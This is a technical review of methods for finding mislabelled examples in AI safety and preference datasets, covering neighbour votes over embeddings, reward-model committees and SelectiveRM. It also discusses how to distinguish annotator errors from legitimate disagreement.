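*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes relabelling data from nine safety datasets, including BeaverTails. Several language models voted on the labels and people settled the disagreements, so no person would see a mistake that all the models made.

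*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) describes a way to measure these missed errors. A program flagged conversations that a language model had probably mislabelled, and people reviewed them. Two people then checked a sample of 5,000 of the 122,883 conversations that the program had not flagged. The sample included 200 conversations that the model had called toxic, because a purely random sample might have contained very few. Users of a neighbour method could do the same, provided they weight each group by its real size. The 69% "hit rate" for Docta is not weighted this way.

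## What it means for two preference pairs to be near each other

A neighbour vote needs a measure of how close two items are, and with preference pairs the choice of measure can reverse the result. Unlike a safety label, which applies to one text, a preference label applies to a comparison between two responses. A vague answer about picking locks is the less harmful response when paired with full instructions and the more harmful one when paired with a refusal.

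The label also depends on the order of the two responses. If the second response is labelled more harmful, swapping the two means the label has to change to "first", although the texts are the same. A measure that ignores order would put a pair and its swapped copy in the same place with opposite labels, which rules out label clusterability. Putting the chosen response first in every pair doesn't help either, because every pair then has the same label and no label can differ from its neighbours'.

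### Joining or subtracting the responses

Imagine an embedding with only two entries, one for how harmful a response is and one for its topic. Pairs A and B are about nearly the same topic, and C is about a different one:

| Pair | First response | Second response | More harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 5) | (0.9, 5) | Second |
| B | (0.8, 5.1) | (0.2, 5.1) | First |
| C | (0.1, 1) | (0.9, 1) | Second |

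One option is concatenation, which joins the two vectors end to end. A becomes (0.1, 5, 0.9, 5), B becomes (0.8, 5.1, 0.2, 5.1) and C becomes (0.1, 1, 0.9, 1). A is a straight-line distance of 1.0 from B and 5.7 from C, so its nearest neighbour is B, which has the opposite label. B is also nearer by cosine similarity, at 0.99 compared with 0.90 for C.

The other option is to subtract the first vector from the second. A and C both become (0.8, 0), and B becomes (−0.6, 0), which is 1.4 away. A's nearest neighbour is now C, which has the same label. Swapping the responses in a pair always reverses the direction of its difference vector.

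The two options are closely related. Adding a pair's two vectors gives a sum that describes what the pair is about and stays the same when the responses swap places. For any two pairs,

(joined distance)² = ½ × (distance between the sums)² + ½ × (distance between the differences)².

For A and B this is ½ × 0.04 + ½ × 1.96 = 1, and for A and C it is ½ × 64 + 0 = 32. Concatenation gives the sums and the differences equal weight, but topics usually vary much more than harm does, so the topic determines which pairs are close. Subtraction ignores the sums. A method could also give the sums a weight between zero and that of the differences. In this example, C is nearer to A than B is if the sums get less than about 3% of the weight of the differences.

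*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar separation with clusters of features inside a language model. For each preference pair, it adds up how often a cluster's features are active in the two responses, which shows whether the cluster is relevant to the pair. It then subtracts one response's count from the other's to show which response the features are more active in. The paper uses this method to describe preference data, not to find label errors.

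A developer could also keep concatenation and add a swapped copy of every pair with the label reversed. B's swapped copy is (0.2, 5.1, 0.8, 5.1), has the label "second" and is 0.2 away from A, so A's nearest neighbour would have the same label as A. But the original B is A's second-nearest neighbour and has the opposite label. With a larger k, the vote would often include both copies of a pair, and their opposite labels would cancel out.

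### What subtraction assumes

Subtraction only works if harm has a similar direction in every topic, so that going from a refusal to full instructions changes the embedding in roughly the same way for locks as for poisons. It can fail when the topic determines which response is better. Adding exact doses makes a response worse if the user wants to poison someone, but better if the user is treating a child's fever. The two differences may look alike, and subtraction has removed the topic information that would distinguish them.

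Subtraction also assumes that other differences between the responses, such as length and style, don't drown out the difference in harm. Suppose the embedding has a third entry for length in hundreds of words. These are the differences for three more invented pairs:

| Pair | Difference in harm, topic and length | More harmful response | Cosine similarity to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.8, 0, 2) | Second | 1 |
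| Q | (−0.8, 0, 2) | First | 0.72 |
| R | (0.8, 0, −2) | Second | −0.72 |

P's nearest neighbour is Q because the second response is 200 words longer in both pairs, even though Q has the opposite label. Differences of this size are realistic, since the two necklace answers in MultiPref differ by about 300 words.

We can partly measure how well real embeddings meet the first assumption. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) compared the internal vectors that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models compute for chosen and rejected responses. The two groups mostly overlapped, but their averages were clearly different. They then trained a linear probe, which scores a response by taking a weighted sum of the entries in its vector. Comparing the scores of two responses is the same as checking which way the difference between their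 vectors points along a single direction, so the probe's accuracy measures how well one shared direction distinguishes chosen from rejected responses.

A probe trained on 500 pairs, using vectors from the smallest Qwen model, identified the chosen response 75% of the time on Nectar, a general preference dataset, but only 58% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where guessing would score 50%. Anthropic's data may be harder partly because what makes a response more helpful can differ from what makes it more harmless.

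Galatolo and Beloucif also report a standardised distance between the two averages of at least 2.6 in every setting. If the groups were bell-shaped along a single axis, a distance of 2.6 would let a classifier sort about 90% of responses correctly. The probes do much worse, so this figure, which combines all the entries of the vectors, overstates how separate the groups are.

A weak shared direction may not be enough for a neighbour vote to identify label errors reliably. Suppose a pair has ten neighbours, and each neighbour's recorded label independently has a 60% chance of matching the pair's true label. The vote flags 63% of wrong labels but also 17% of correct ones. If 20% of the labels are wrong, about half of the flags are false alarms.

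Similar wording causes a related problem. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) describes sets of three texts: an opinion, a text that agrees with it in different words, and a text that contradicts it in almost the same words. Cosine similarity can rank the contradiction as closer to the opinion. The paper treats the stance as a small part of the embedding and the rest as interference. Keeping only the relevant part would help with preference pairs too, but a developer needs a way to find it.

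Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and it needs no labels. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses it to look for preference directions, but notes that the sign of each direction is arbitrary. The analysis might find a line running from refusals to instructions without showing which end people prefer. The first direction it finds might also be length, if length varies most.

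### Splitting pairs into single conversations

Zhu and colleagues first avoided the problem by not representing pairs at all. They split each of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs into two conversations and labelled the chosen one "harmless" and the other "harmful". Most of the paired conversations differ only in the assistant's last response, so they also added the last responses as separate items with the same labels. Their method estimated this noise transition matrix:

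| True label | Recorded as "harmless" | Recorded as "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| Harmful | 50.2% | 49.8% |

The rows are identical, so under this estimate the recorded labels give no information about the true ones. Both error rates are about one half, which would make about half of all the labels wrong, but the method changed 15.11% of them.

Splitting the pairs is enough to produce this result. The two conversations in a pair share nearly all their text, so each is likely to be the other's nearest neighbour, and they always have opposite labels. If every conversation's nearest neighbour were the other half of its pair, the share of "harmful" conversations whose nearest neighbour is also "harmful" would be zero, which is lower than if the labels were assigned at random.

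The estimator can't represent neighbouring labels that agree less often than chance. In the notation used earlier, c₂ − c₁² equals p(1 − p)(a − b)², which is never negative. Here c₁ is 0.5, so c₂ can't be lower than 0.25, and it equals 0.25 only if annotators mark harmful and harmless texts as "harmful" equally often. When neighbours disagree more often than chance, this is the closest fit, and it gives the matrix above.

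The share of nearest neighbours that are both "harmful" can fall to chance even if only some of them are two halves of the same pair. Suppose the labels of other neighbouring conversations agree 60% of the time, so that both are "harmful" 30% of the time. If the other half is the nearest neighbour in just one case out of six, both are "harmful" only 25% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance.

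Zhu and colleagues instead attribute the low estimate to pairs in which both conversations are harmful, since splitting such a pair still gives the two conversations opposite labels. If the two conversations were equally harmful or equally harmless in 80% of the pairs, 40% of the labels would be wrong even if the annotators had made no mistakes. The annotators judged only which response was worse, but splitting the pairs treats their answers as judgments of whether each conversation was harmful.

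The embedding may also have contained little information about the last response. Galatolo and Beloucif could distinguish chosen from rejected responses when they averaged a model's vectors over the response alone, but not when they included the prompt in the average. Embedding a whole conversation similarly mixes the last response with everything before it.

BERT, trained and tested on the original labels, reached 49.7% accuracy, and GPT-2 reached 50.3%. Models that can't tell the halves of a pair apart should score about 50%, because a classifier that gives both halves the same answer gets exactly one of them right.

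After cleaning, the diagonal entries of the estimated matrix were 77.2% and 76.2%. BERT's accuracy rose to 68.8% on the cleaned test labels and from 48.0% to 63.2% on the consensus set, which contains only the conversations whose labels the method left unchanged. After cleaning, GPT-2's accuracy was 65.8% on the cleaned test labels and 61.5% on the consensus set.

Much of this improvement could come from recognising topics. For example, 100 pairs about poisons give 100 "harmful" and 100 "harmless" conversations. A classifier that calls everything about poisons harmful matches half of these labels. If cleaning changes 30 of the "harmless" labels to "harmful", the same classifier matches 130 of the 200 cleaned labels, or 65%. The consensus set leaves out the 30 changed conversations, so the classifier matches 100 of the 170 labels in that set, or 59%.

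If cleaning did the reverse for innocent topics, changing 15% of the labels would produce these scores across the whole dataset. These scores are only a few points below the real ones, although this classifier can never identify the worse of two responses.

The changes can still make sense as safety labels. In one conversation, a user asks for an undetectable poison and the assistant suggests something with a delayed effect. The method changed the label from "harmless" to "harmful", which is reasonable. But the original annotator may have been right too, if the other response was even worse.

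### Keeping the pairs whole

In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues joined the two conversations in each pair into a single text, labeled 1 if the second conversation was more harmful and 0 otherwise. The method flagged 5.4% of the pairs, about a third of the share it had changed when the conversations were split.

Joining the texts of two responses may lose even more information about their order than joining their vectors. The embedding model they used averages its internal vectors over the whole text. Averaging the two responses in the first toy example gives (0.5, 5) for pair A, (0.5, 5.1) for B and (0.5, 1) for C. The harm entry is the same for all three pairs, and nothing shows which response came first. The real model takes word order into account, so some of this information probably survives.

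Long conversations may also be a problem because the model, by default, processes only the first 384 word pieces of a text. If Zhu and colleagues kept this setting, the embeddings of many pairs would leave out part of the second conversation, including the last response, which distinguishes it from the first.

They don't report an estimated matrix for the whole pairs, which might have shown whether neighbouring pairs had matching labels more often than chance. They do list some of the flagged pairs, including these four:

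| User's request | Response the method considered worse | Response the annotator considered worse | Was the annotator wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying on Airbnb guests with cameras | Asks if the user means a security camera and needs permission | Asks whether that would be illegal and immoral | Probably |
| Secretly filming a woman | Explains how to hide the recording device | Advises ignoring a threat from the person being recorded | Probably |
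| Finding someone to steal money from | Advises earning money instead | Explains that taking money requires permission | Arguable |
| Posting a bomb to a friend | Refuses and warns of the danger | Refuses and apologises for not helping | Arguable |

In the last two pairs, neither response helps the user, so it is hard to say that one is more harmful. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that ranking two harmful or two safe conversations can be subjective. They did not have anyone recheck a sample of the flagged pairs, so the precision is unknown.

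They also trained Llama 2 on the pairs, using both orders of each pair with the appropriate labels. These are its accuracies in percent:

| Training labels | Test labels from the same source | Consensus set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 70.2 |
| Cleaned | 70.3 | 72.2 |

The gain is 6.6 points when the test labels change along with the training labels, but only 2.0 points on the consensus set. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from changing the test labels. Even the model trained on the original labels scores 6.4 points higher when it is tested on the consensus set.

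The figures aren't quite consistent, though. Leaving out 5.4% of the pairs could raise accuracy from 63.7% to at most 67.4%, even if the model had been wrong about all of them. The consensus set would have to leave out at least 9% of the test pairs to reach 70.2%. Either the method flagged a larger share of the test data than of the dataset as a whole, or the two results come from different training runs. With no margin of error reported, a two-point gain is weak evidence that the flagged labels were wrong.

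### Vectors from models trained on preferences

A model can also learn to represent a pair. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *LRHP*, joined both responses into one text and added a special token at the end. They trained a version of Llama 3 to predict from that token's vector which response people had preferred, shuffling the order so that the preferred response came first half the time. This vector then represents the pair. They used 849,000 pairs from nine datasets, including 86,000 from Anthropic.

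They used these vectors to select training data. For each available pair, they calculated its average cosine distance to a sample of pairs showing the kind of preference they wanted. They trained a reward model on the closest 80,000 and then on Anthropic's data. These are the shares of test pairs that the Llama 3 reward models ranked correctly, in percent:

| Extra training pairs | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
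|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 71.8 |
| Chosen at random | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Closest by ordinary Llama 3 vectors | 73.0 | 73.5 |
| Closest by learned pair vectors | 75.1 | 75.8 |

The learned vectors are better at finding pairs that reflect a similar preference, but this doesn't show that they can find wrong labels. Wang and colleagues suggest using the vectors to filter preference data but leave this to future work.

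Galatolo and Beloucif argue that the probe's accuracy of about 60% on Anthropic's data is close to the best possible, because annotators agree only about 63% of the time. But reward models can reach 70% or more, so noisy labels can't be the only reason the probe does poorly.

Using learned vectors to check labels is circular if the model learned from those same labels. The model may have memorised individual mistakes, as any network trained on noisy labels can, though this is less likely in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the model saw each pair only once.

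A widespread bias is more dangerous because the model can learn it from thousands of other pairs. Suppose most annotators choose the longer response even when it is padded. The model learns to predict their choices from length, so pairs in which the second response is longer end up close together, mostly labeled "second". If a careful annotator chooses a first response that is shorter but better, the vote among neighboring pairs will flag that label. Removing flagged labels would then discard correct labels and leave the biased ones in the dataset.

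As with confident learning, a developer can train the model on one part of the dataset and check the labels in another. The neighbours should also come from the part the model hasn't seen, since their positions would otherwise depend on their own labels. Splitting the dataset this way doesn't remove a bias that both parts share. An embedding trained on different annotators' preferences would avoid using the labels under test, but might reflect other biases.

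An embedding might also fail to represent some preferences at all. Galatolo and Beloucif found that pretrained models separated the averages of chosen and rejected responses in PRISM, whose raters come from many countries. This separation was much smaller or absent after fine-tuning on instructions and preferences, although the same kind of training usually increased the separation on standard preference datasets.

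### Frozen reward-model embeddings

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used vectors from an existing reward model and kept them fixed while they trained a small network to predict scores. Their method, SelectiveRM, works on single responses with ratings, not on pairs. It matches each item i to the network's prediction for some item j at a cost of

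(distance between the embeddings of i and j)² + loss between i's label and the prediction for j.

A label that contradicts the predictions for similar items gets a high mismatch score. The method finds the set of matches with the lowest total mismatch that covers only part of the data, for example 80% if the expected share of wrong labels is 20%, and leaves the rest out of that training step.

They turned the ratings in three datasets into high and low labels and reversed 20% of the training labels. The table gives the mean squared error on unchanged test labels, where lower is better. The second row uses Zhu, Song and Liu's neighbour-based estimate of the noise transition matrix.

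| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Neighbour-based noise matrix | 0.078 | 0.115 | 0.079 |
| SelectiveRM without embedding distances | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

The distances between embeddings account for only about a tenth to a sixth of SelectiveRM's improvement over ordinary training. Most of the improvement comes from leaving out labels that don't fit the network's predictions, a method closer to loss ranking than to a neighbour vote.

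Freezing the embeddings stops the reversed labels from changing them, but it doesn't rule out circularity. The reward model was trained on public preference data, probably including these three datasets with their original labels, so its embeddings could make the artificial errors unusually easy to spot. This is less of a concern with general-purpose models, whose embeddings Pan and colleagues also tested on PKU-SafeRLHF. With embeddings from a small Qwen model, SelectiveRM still reduced the error from 0.087 to 0.066, so earlier training on the labels can't explain the whole effect.

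They also used confident learning to estimate the noise in common datasets. It flagged between 1% and 6% of the labels in the three test datasets, but 39% in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They apparently split Anthropic's pairs into single responses, since they count 321,600 items, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the training set. The 39% is therefore probably inflated for the same reason as the chance-level matrix, and doesn't mean that 39% of the annotators' choices were wrong.

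### The lack of tests on pairs

Little work from 2025 or 2026 uses neighbours or clusters to find wrong labels in preference pairs. Min and colleagues come closest. In their test with deliberately reversed pairs, the influence method outperformed several outlier detectors, including one based on nearest neighbours.

But that detector flags items that are far from their neighbours, whereas a neighbour vote flags items whose labels differ from their neighbours'. Reversing the label on an ordinary pair doesn't necessarily make the pair an outlier. A direct test would reverse some labels in one set of pairs and compare how well the same neighbour vote finds them with concatenation, subtraction and learned vectors.

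## Whether cleaned preference data trains better models

Another way to test a cleaning method is to train one model on the original preference pairs and another on the cleaned pairs, then compare their responses. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) does this for 13 methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. None of the 13 uses a vote among embedding neighbours, so the benchmark shows what cleaning can achieve, but geometric methods have yet to match those results.

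### How PrefCleanBench works

Ten of the methods combine one of five ways of choosing suspicious pairs with one of two treatments, removing the pairs or reversing their labels. They choose pairs in these ways:

- Six public reward models score both responses. The method flags the pair if at least four of them give the rejected response the higher score.
- The same six models score the responses, but the method flags the pair only if all six score the rejected response higher.
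- Eight models trained on the dataset itself score the responses. The method averages their reward gaps (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's) and flags the pairs with the lowest averages.
- GPT-4o rates both responses from 1 to 10. The method flags the pair if the rejected response gets the higher rating.
- A language model measures how much easier each response is to predict when it follows the prompt. The method flags pairs by the difference between the two responses.

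The other three methods only remove pairs. One applies the same prediction measure to the chosen response alone. The remaining two ignore the preference labels and keep 6,000 prompts each, either those with the most topic tags or a set with varied tags.

Yeh and Li applied each method to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (160,800 training pairs), PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996), HelpSteer2 (8,677) and UltraFeedback (54,825), whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings. They then trained Llama 3 8B, first to imitate the chosen responses and then with direct preference optimisation on the pairs. Reversing a label therefore also changes which response the model imitates.

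The trained models were compared on average reward and win-tie rate. Average reward is the mean score that a model's responses receive from a reward model not used for cleaning. Win-tie rate is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rates the response from the model trained on cleaned data at least as highly as the one from the model trained on the original data.

### The results

These are the average rewards, which are only comparable within a column:

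| How the method chooses pairs | Treatment | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Most of six reward models | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six reward models | Reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six reward models | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six reward models | Reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
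| Reward gap | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap | Reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o ratings | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o ratings | Reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Prediction measure, both responses | Remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Prediction measure, both responses | Reverse | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |
| Prediction measure, chosen response | Remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
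| Prompts with the most tags | Remove the rest | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Prompts with varied tags | Remove the rest | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removing the pairs that most of the six reward models rejected gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. Many of the other methods made the model worse.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since Yeh and Li don't report repeated training runs. When they removed 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of Anthropic's pairs by reward gap, the average rewards were 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06. These averages differ by up to 0.40, which is more than the majority vote's gains on UltraFeedback (0.14) and HelpSteer2 (0.33).

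The gains on Anthropic's data (1.29) and PKU-SafeRLHF (2.16) are much larger, and four other base models also improved on both datasets. The majority vote raised the average reward for only two of those four models on UltraFeedback and one on HelpSteer2. Yeh and Li also trained Llama 3 with seven other algorithms. Across all eight algorithms and four datasets, the majority vote raised the reward in 30 of 32 combinations.

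### Why removing pairs works better than reversing them

Removing pairs gave a higher average reward than reversing their labels in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. One reason is that reversing a correct label creates a new error, while removing the pair only makes the dataset smaller.

The skilled detector from the first section flags 250 of 1,000 labels. Of the flagged labels, 150 are wrong, and the detector misses 50 other errors. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 750 pairs with 50 wrong labels, or 6.7%. Reversing the flagged labels instead corrects 150 but makes 100 correct ones wrong, so 15% of the 1,000 labels are wrong. If more than half of the flags were false alarms, reversing would add more errors than it corrected.

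The other reason to remove pairs rather than reverse their labels is that some pairs have no right label. If both responses explain how to commit a burglary, reversing the label teaches the model to prefer the other set of instructions, while removing the pair keeps both out of training.

Vague prompts cause a similar problem. Yeh and Li compared 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged with 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs tended to have clear instructions or specific questions. Many of the flagged pairs had prompts such as a simple greeting, or a request for product descriptions that gave no product details. The responses to these prompts were usually generic or made up, so neither response in the pair was worth learning from.

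An earlier paper from the same group, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, examined these problems in Anthropic's data. They point to earlier work in which disagreement between a committee of reward models and the human labels helped to identify annotators' mistakes. They also had people re-annotate a sample of pairs, with the option of calling both responses bad, and identified six sources of unreliability. The last two columns give each source's share of the pairs on which the new annotators disagreed with one another, and of those where they agreed that both responses were bad:

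| Source | Example | Annotators disagreed | Both responses bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | The user asks for more date ideas, and the chosen response only talks about board games | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question | One response suggests Legoland and the other suggests shopping | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | One response asks about the user's needs and the other recommends a product | 29% | 25% |
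| Different thresholds | Neither response helps much with meeting people in a new city | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful advice in both | Both responses help the user rob a neighbour | 0% | 39% |
| Wrong or irrelevant content in both | Neither response understands the user's joke | 4% | 36% |

Only the first source is clearly a label error, but its 2% share doesn't mean mislabelling is rare in the dataset. If the original annotator made an obvious mistake, the new annotators would probably all prefer the other response, and the pair would appear in neither column.

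On PKU-SafeRLHF, reversing the labels that most of the six reward models rejected cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.18. This is the largest change from reversal, but it is weaker evidence against the method than its size suggests, because removing pairs can cause a similar drop. Removing only the pairs that all six models rejected cut the reward to 3.27, while removing every pair that a majority rejected, which includes those pairs, raised it to 8.48.

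Yeh and Li don't explain this. Perhaps the pairs that only four or five models rejected caused most of the harm, or some training runs went badly. Excluding PKU-SafeRLHF, removal still did better in 11 of 15 comparisons.

### Whether a higher reward means better data

A committee of reward models selects which pairs to remove, and another reward model scores the trained model's answers. If all these reward models give longer answers higher scores, the committee will tend to remove pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. The trained model will then write longer answers and get a higher average reward, even if people don't prefer those answers.

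Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models, and the majority vote with removal usually still came first. But this doesn't rule out a shared bias, and one of the two has the same design as a committee member.

Win-tie rates judged by GPT-4o are a less circular test of the reward-model methods. Majority vote with removal scored between 65% and 77%, but with only 200 prompts, each rate has a margin of error of six or seven points.

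A win-tie rate above 50% doesn't prove that a model has improved, because ties count in its favour. If GPT-4o judged two equally good models to be tied on 20% of prompts, each would win 40% of the time and have a win-tie rate of 60%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, reversing the labels that the majority vote flagged halved the average reward but still gave a win-tie rate of 55%.

Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's judgments with a human annotator's on 50 prompts from Anthropic's data and reported high agreement. The agreement is useful evidence for that comparison, but 50 prompts are too few to detect modest biases.

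Methods that ignore the labels also improved results. Keeping 6,000 varied prompts raised the average reward on Anthropic's data from 6.00 to 6.77, about 60% of the majority vote's gain, although it kept only a small fraction of the data. Keeping the prompts with the most tags gave the highest win-tie rates on Anthropic's data (76%) and PKU-SafeRLHF (78%). Better prompts, or simply less training, might therefore explain part of the majority vote's gain. To find out, Yeh and Li would have needed to remove the same number of pairs at random and train on the rest.

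The paper's explanation for why the committee does better than GPT-4o is also incomplete. The paper argues that when both responses are harmful, GPT-4o has to pick one, so it keeps the pair about half the time, while the committee's votes are mixed and more likely to remove it. But if each of the six models chose at random, at least four would reject the human label only 34% of the time, which is less often than GPT-4o would. The committee would remove more of these pairs than GPT-4o only if GPT-4o often rated both responses the same, since the GPT-4o method keeps tied pairs.

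A reward model's disagreement with a label doesn't prove that the label is wrong. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small reward model trained on Anthropic's preference pairs. After training, the model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs, often when the pair was ambiguous. On 8% of the pairs, an earlier version of the model agreed with the human label but the version trained on Anthropic's data did not. The pairs a reward model flags therefore depend partly on its training.

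GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions had ranked the same way as the annotators, but on only 34% of the pairs that both had ranked the opposite way. Human labeling errors may explain the drop, or the models may have similar standards of helpfulness and harm that differ from the annotators'.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that their benchmark can't measure how many wrong labels a method misses or how many correct ones it flags. A method could remove many sincere judgments and still raise the average reward.

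Tests with definite answers avoid some of this circularity. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, used a reward model to check five public preference datasets, and in four of them it agreed with only 70% to 80% of the recorded choices. They built a new dataset from pairs with good prompts whose recorded choice matched the reward model's ranking. They then compared the trained models on 14 benchmarks, including mathematics and programming problems:

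| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, average score | Qwen 2.5 7B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best original dataset | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| First filtered mixture, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| Final mixture, 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The first mixture is 37% smaller than the best original dataset and does slightly better on average, but it does worse on programming and on following instructions. Djuhera and colleagues found that filtering had left too few questions asking for information or reasoning. They added 20,000 pairs, mostly about mathematics and programming, and 3,000 of these had prompts of only average quality.

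The improvement came from a combination of filters, and reportedly no single filter was enough. The results therefore show that careful selection can help, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from removing label errors.

### SelectiveRM and artificial errors

Among recent methods for noisy preference data, SelectiveRM, from Pan and colleagues, is the closest to a neighbour vote. It matches recorded labels to a network's predictions for the same or similar responses and leaves out the labels that fit worst. This is a form of optimal transport, which matches two sets of items with the smallest total mismatch. Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label, including the wrong ones.

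Suppose A, B and C are nearly identical responses, and D is very different, with a squared embedding distance of 1 from the others. C's label is wrong. To keep the numbers simple, the cost of a match here is the squared distance plus the squared difference between label and prediction:

| Response | Recorded label | Prediction | Cheapest match for its label | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | A's own prediction | 0.01 |
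| B | 1 | 0.9 | B's own prediction | 0.01 |
| C | 0 (wrong) | 0.9 | C's own prediction | 0.81 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | D's own prediction | 0.01 |

If the method has to match three of the four labels, it leaves out C's. Without the embedding distance, it could match C's label to D's prediction at a cost of 0.01, and nothing would distinguish C's label from D's correct one. With the distance included, the cost of that match is 1.01.

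The method would also leave out C if its label were correct but unusual. Pan and colleagues' proof assumes that responses with similar embeddings have similar true ratings, which is a graded version of label clusterability. They acknowledge that the method may fail when systematic errors look like a real pattern.

Their tests don't show how often this happens, because they reversed the labels at random. They chose three datasets in which confident learning had flagged few labels, so that they could treat the original labels as correct. They didn't test on Anthropic's data, where confident learning had flagged far more labels, or on SHP, another collection of human preferences, where it had flagged 48%.

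SelectiveRM's mean squared error on PKU-SafeRLHF rose only from 0.052 to 0.057 as the share of artificially reversed labels increased from 5% to 20%.

Pan and colleagues also trained assistants with the resulting reward models and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judge whether the assistants' responses to harmful requests were safe. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of safe responses rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench, a set of attacks on AI models, and from 21.7% to 26.8% on a set of requests for toxic content. The HarmBench gain is small enough that, with 2,000 prompts, it could be chance.

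Papers from the summer of 2026 still test their methods on artificial errors. *PLC-DPO* (2026) tests its method with up to 30% of pairs reversed at random. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) also uses random reversals. It compares its method with one that needs a few hundred trusted pairs, but three language models checked those pairs, and a label was changed only if all three marked it as wrong. Random reversals are easier to find than people's mistakes, so good results on them may not carry over to real data.

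### What a test on real errors would need

A test on real errors would need people to judge the pairs again without seeing the original label or knowing which pairs a method had flagged. They should be able to answer that both responses are good, both are bad, or the choice depends on the user. Otherwise the test would count forced choices as errors. Yeh, Wang and colleagues found that options like these made the feedback more reliable.

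The sample should include both flagged and unflagged pairs, with each group weighted by its size in the dataset. Re-judging about 400 flagged pairs would estimate the share of flagged pairs with wrong labels to within five percentage points. Yeh and Li suggest a benchmark with partly verified labels for this purpose.

To test whether cleaning improves a model, researchers could make three versions of the dataset, removing the same number of pairs by neighbour vote, by reward-model committee and at random. They would need to train several models on each version, because a single run may be unusually good or bad. People should compare the models' responses, since a reward model may share the biases of the models that chose which pairs to remove. If there are no ties, about 800 comparisons would reliably detect a model that wins 55% of the time, while 200 would be enough only if it wins 60%.

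Yeh and Li estimate that rating Anthropic's 160,800 pairs cost about $350 with GPT-4o and took less than six hours on four high-end GPUs with a committee of six reward models. A neighbour vote with a small embedding model would take much less money and computing time, so it could be useful for choosing which pairs people should check even if it were less accurate than the committee.

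## Telling an error from a legitimate disagreement

A label that looks out of place may be a mistake, a close call that the annotator would decide differently another day, or a sincere opinion that few others share. The recorded label is the same in all three cases. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) points out that a low agreement score also doesn't show whether annotators made errors, saw the matter differently or had vague guidelines.

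### Error, instability and dissent

Three definitions separate these cases:

- An **error**, as before, is a label that differs from the one the instructions call for.
- An **unstable answer** is one that the same annotator would often change if asked again, although the text and the instructions are the same.
- A **considered dissent** is a minority judgment that the annotator would repeat and can defend under the instructions.

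*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "human label variation" for every plausible difference between labels, including those that arise because a text is ambiguous or an annotator is unsure. It avoids "disagreement", which implies that the views can't all be right.

Asking people twice helps to sort these cases, but it isn't enough. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, imagine two annotators who each judge the same remarks on two occasions:

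| Remark | First annotator | Second annotator | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're being ridiculous." | Offensive, offensive | Not, not | They have different standards |
| "Oh, that's just perfect." | Offensive, not | Not, offensive | The remark is unclear without its context |
| "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." | Not, not | Offensive, not | The second annotator slipped once |
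| "Whatever you say, boss." | Offensive, offensive | Not, not | Both find sarcasm offensive, but the second annotator keeps missing it |

The first and last remarks get exactly the same answers, even though one is a considered disagreement and the other is an error the annotator makes every time. To tell them apart, someone has to ask the second annotator for a reason.

Refusals are a harder case. Suppose an assistant refuses a request, and one annotator finds the refusal prudent while another finds it preachy and prefers the response that complies. Whether the second annotator has made an error depends on the instructions:

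- If they ask which response is better overall, tone is a valid reason and the choice is a considered dissent.
- If they ask which response is less harmful and define harm as helping someone do damage, tone is irrelevant. The choice is an error, however sincere it is.
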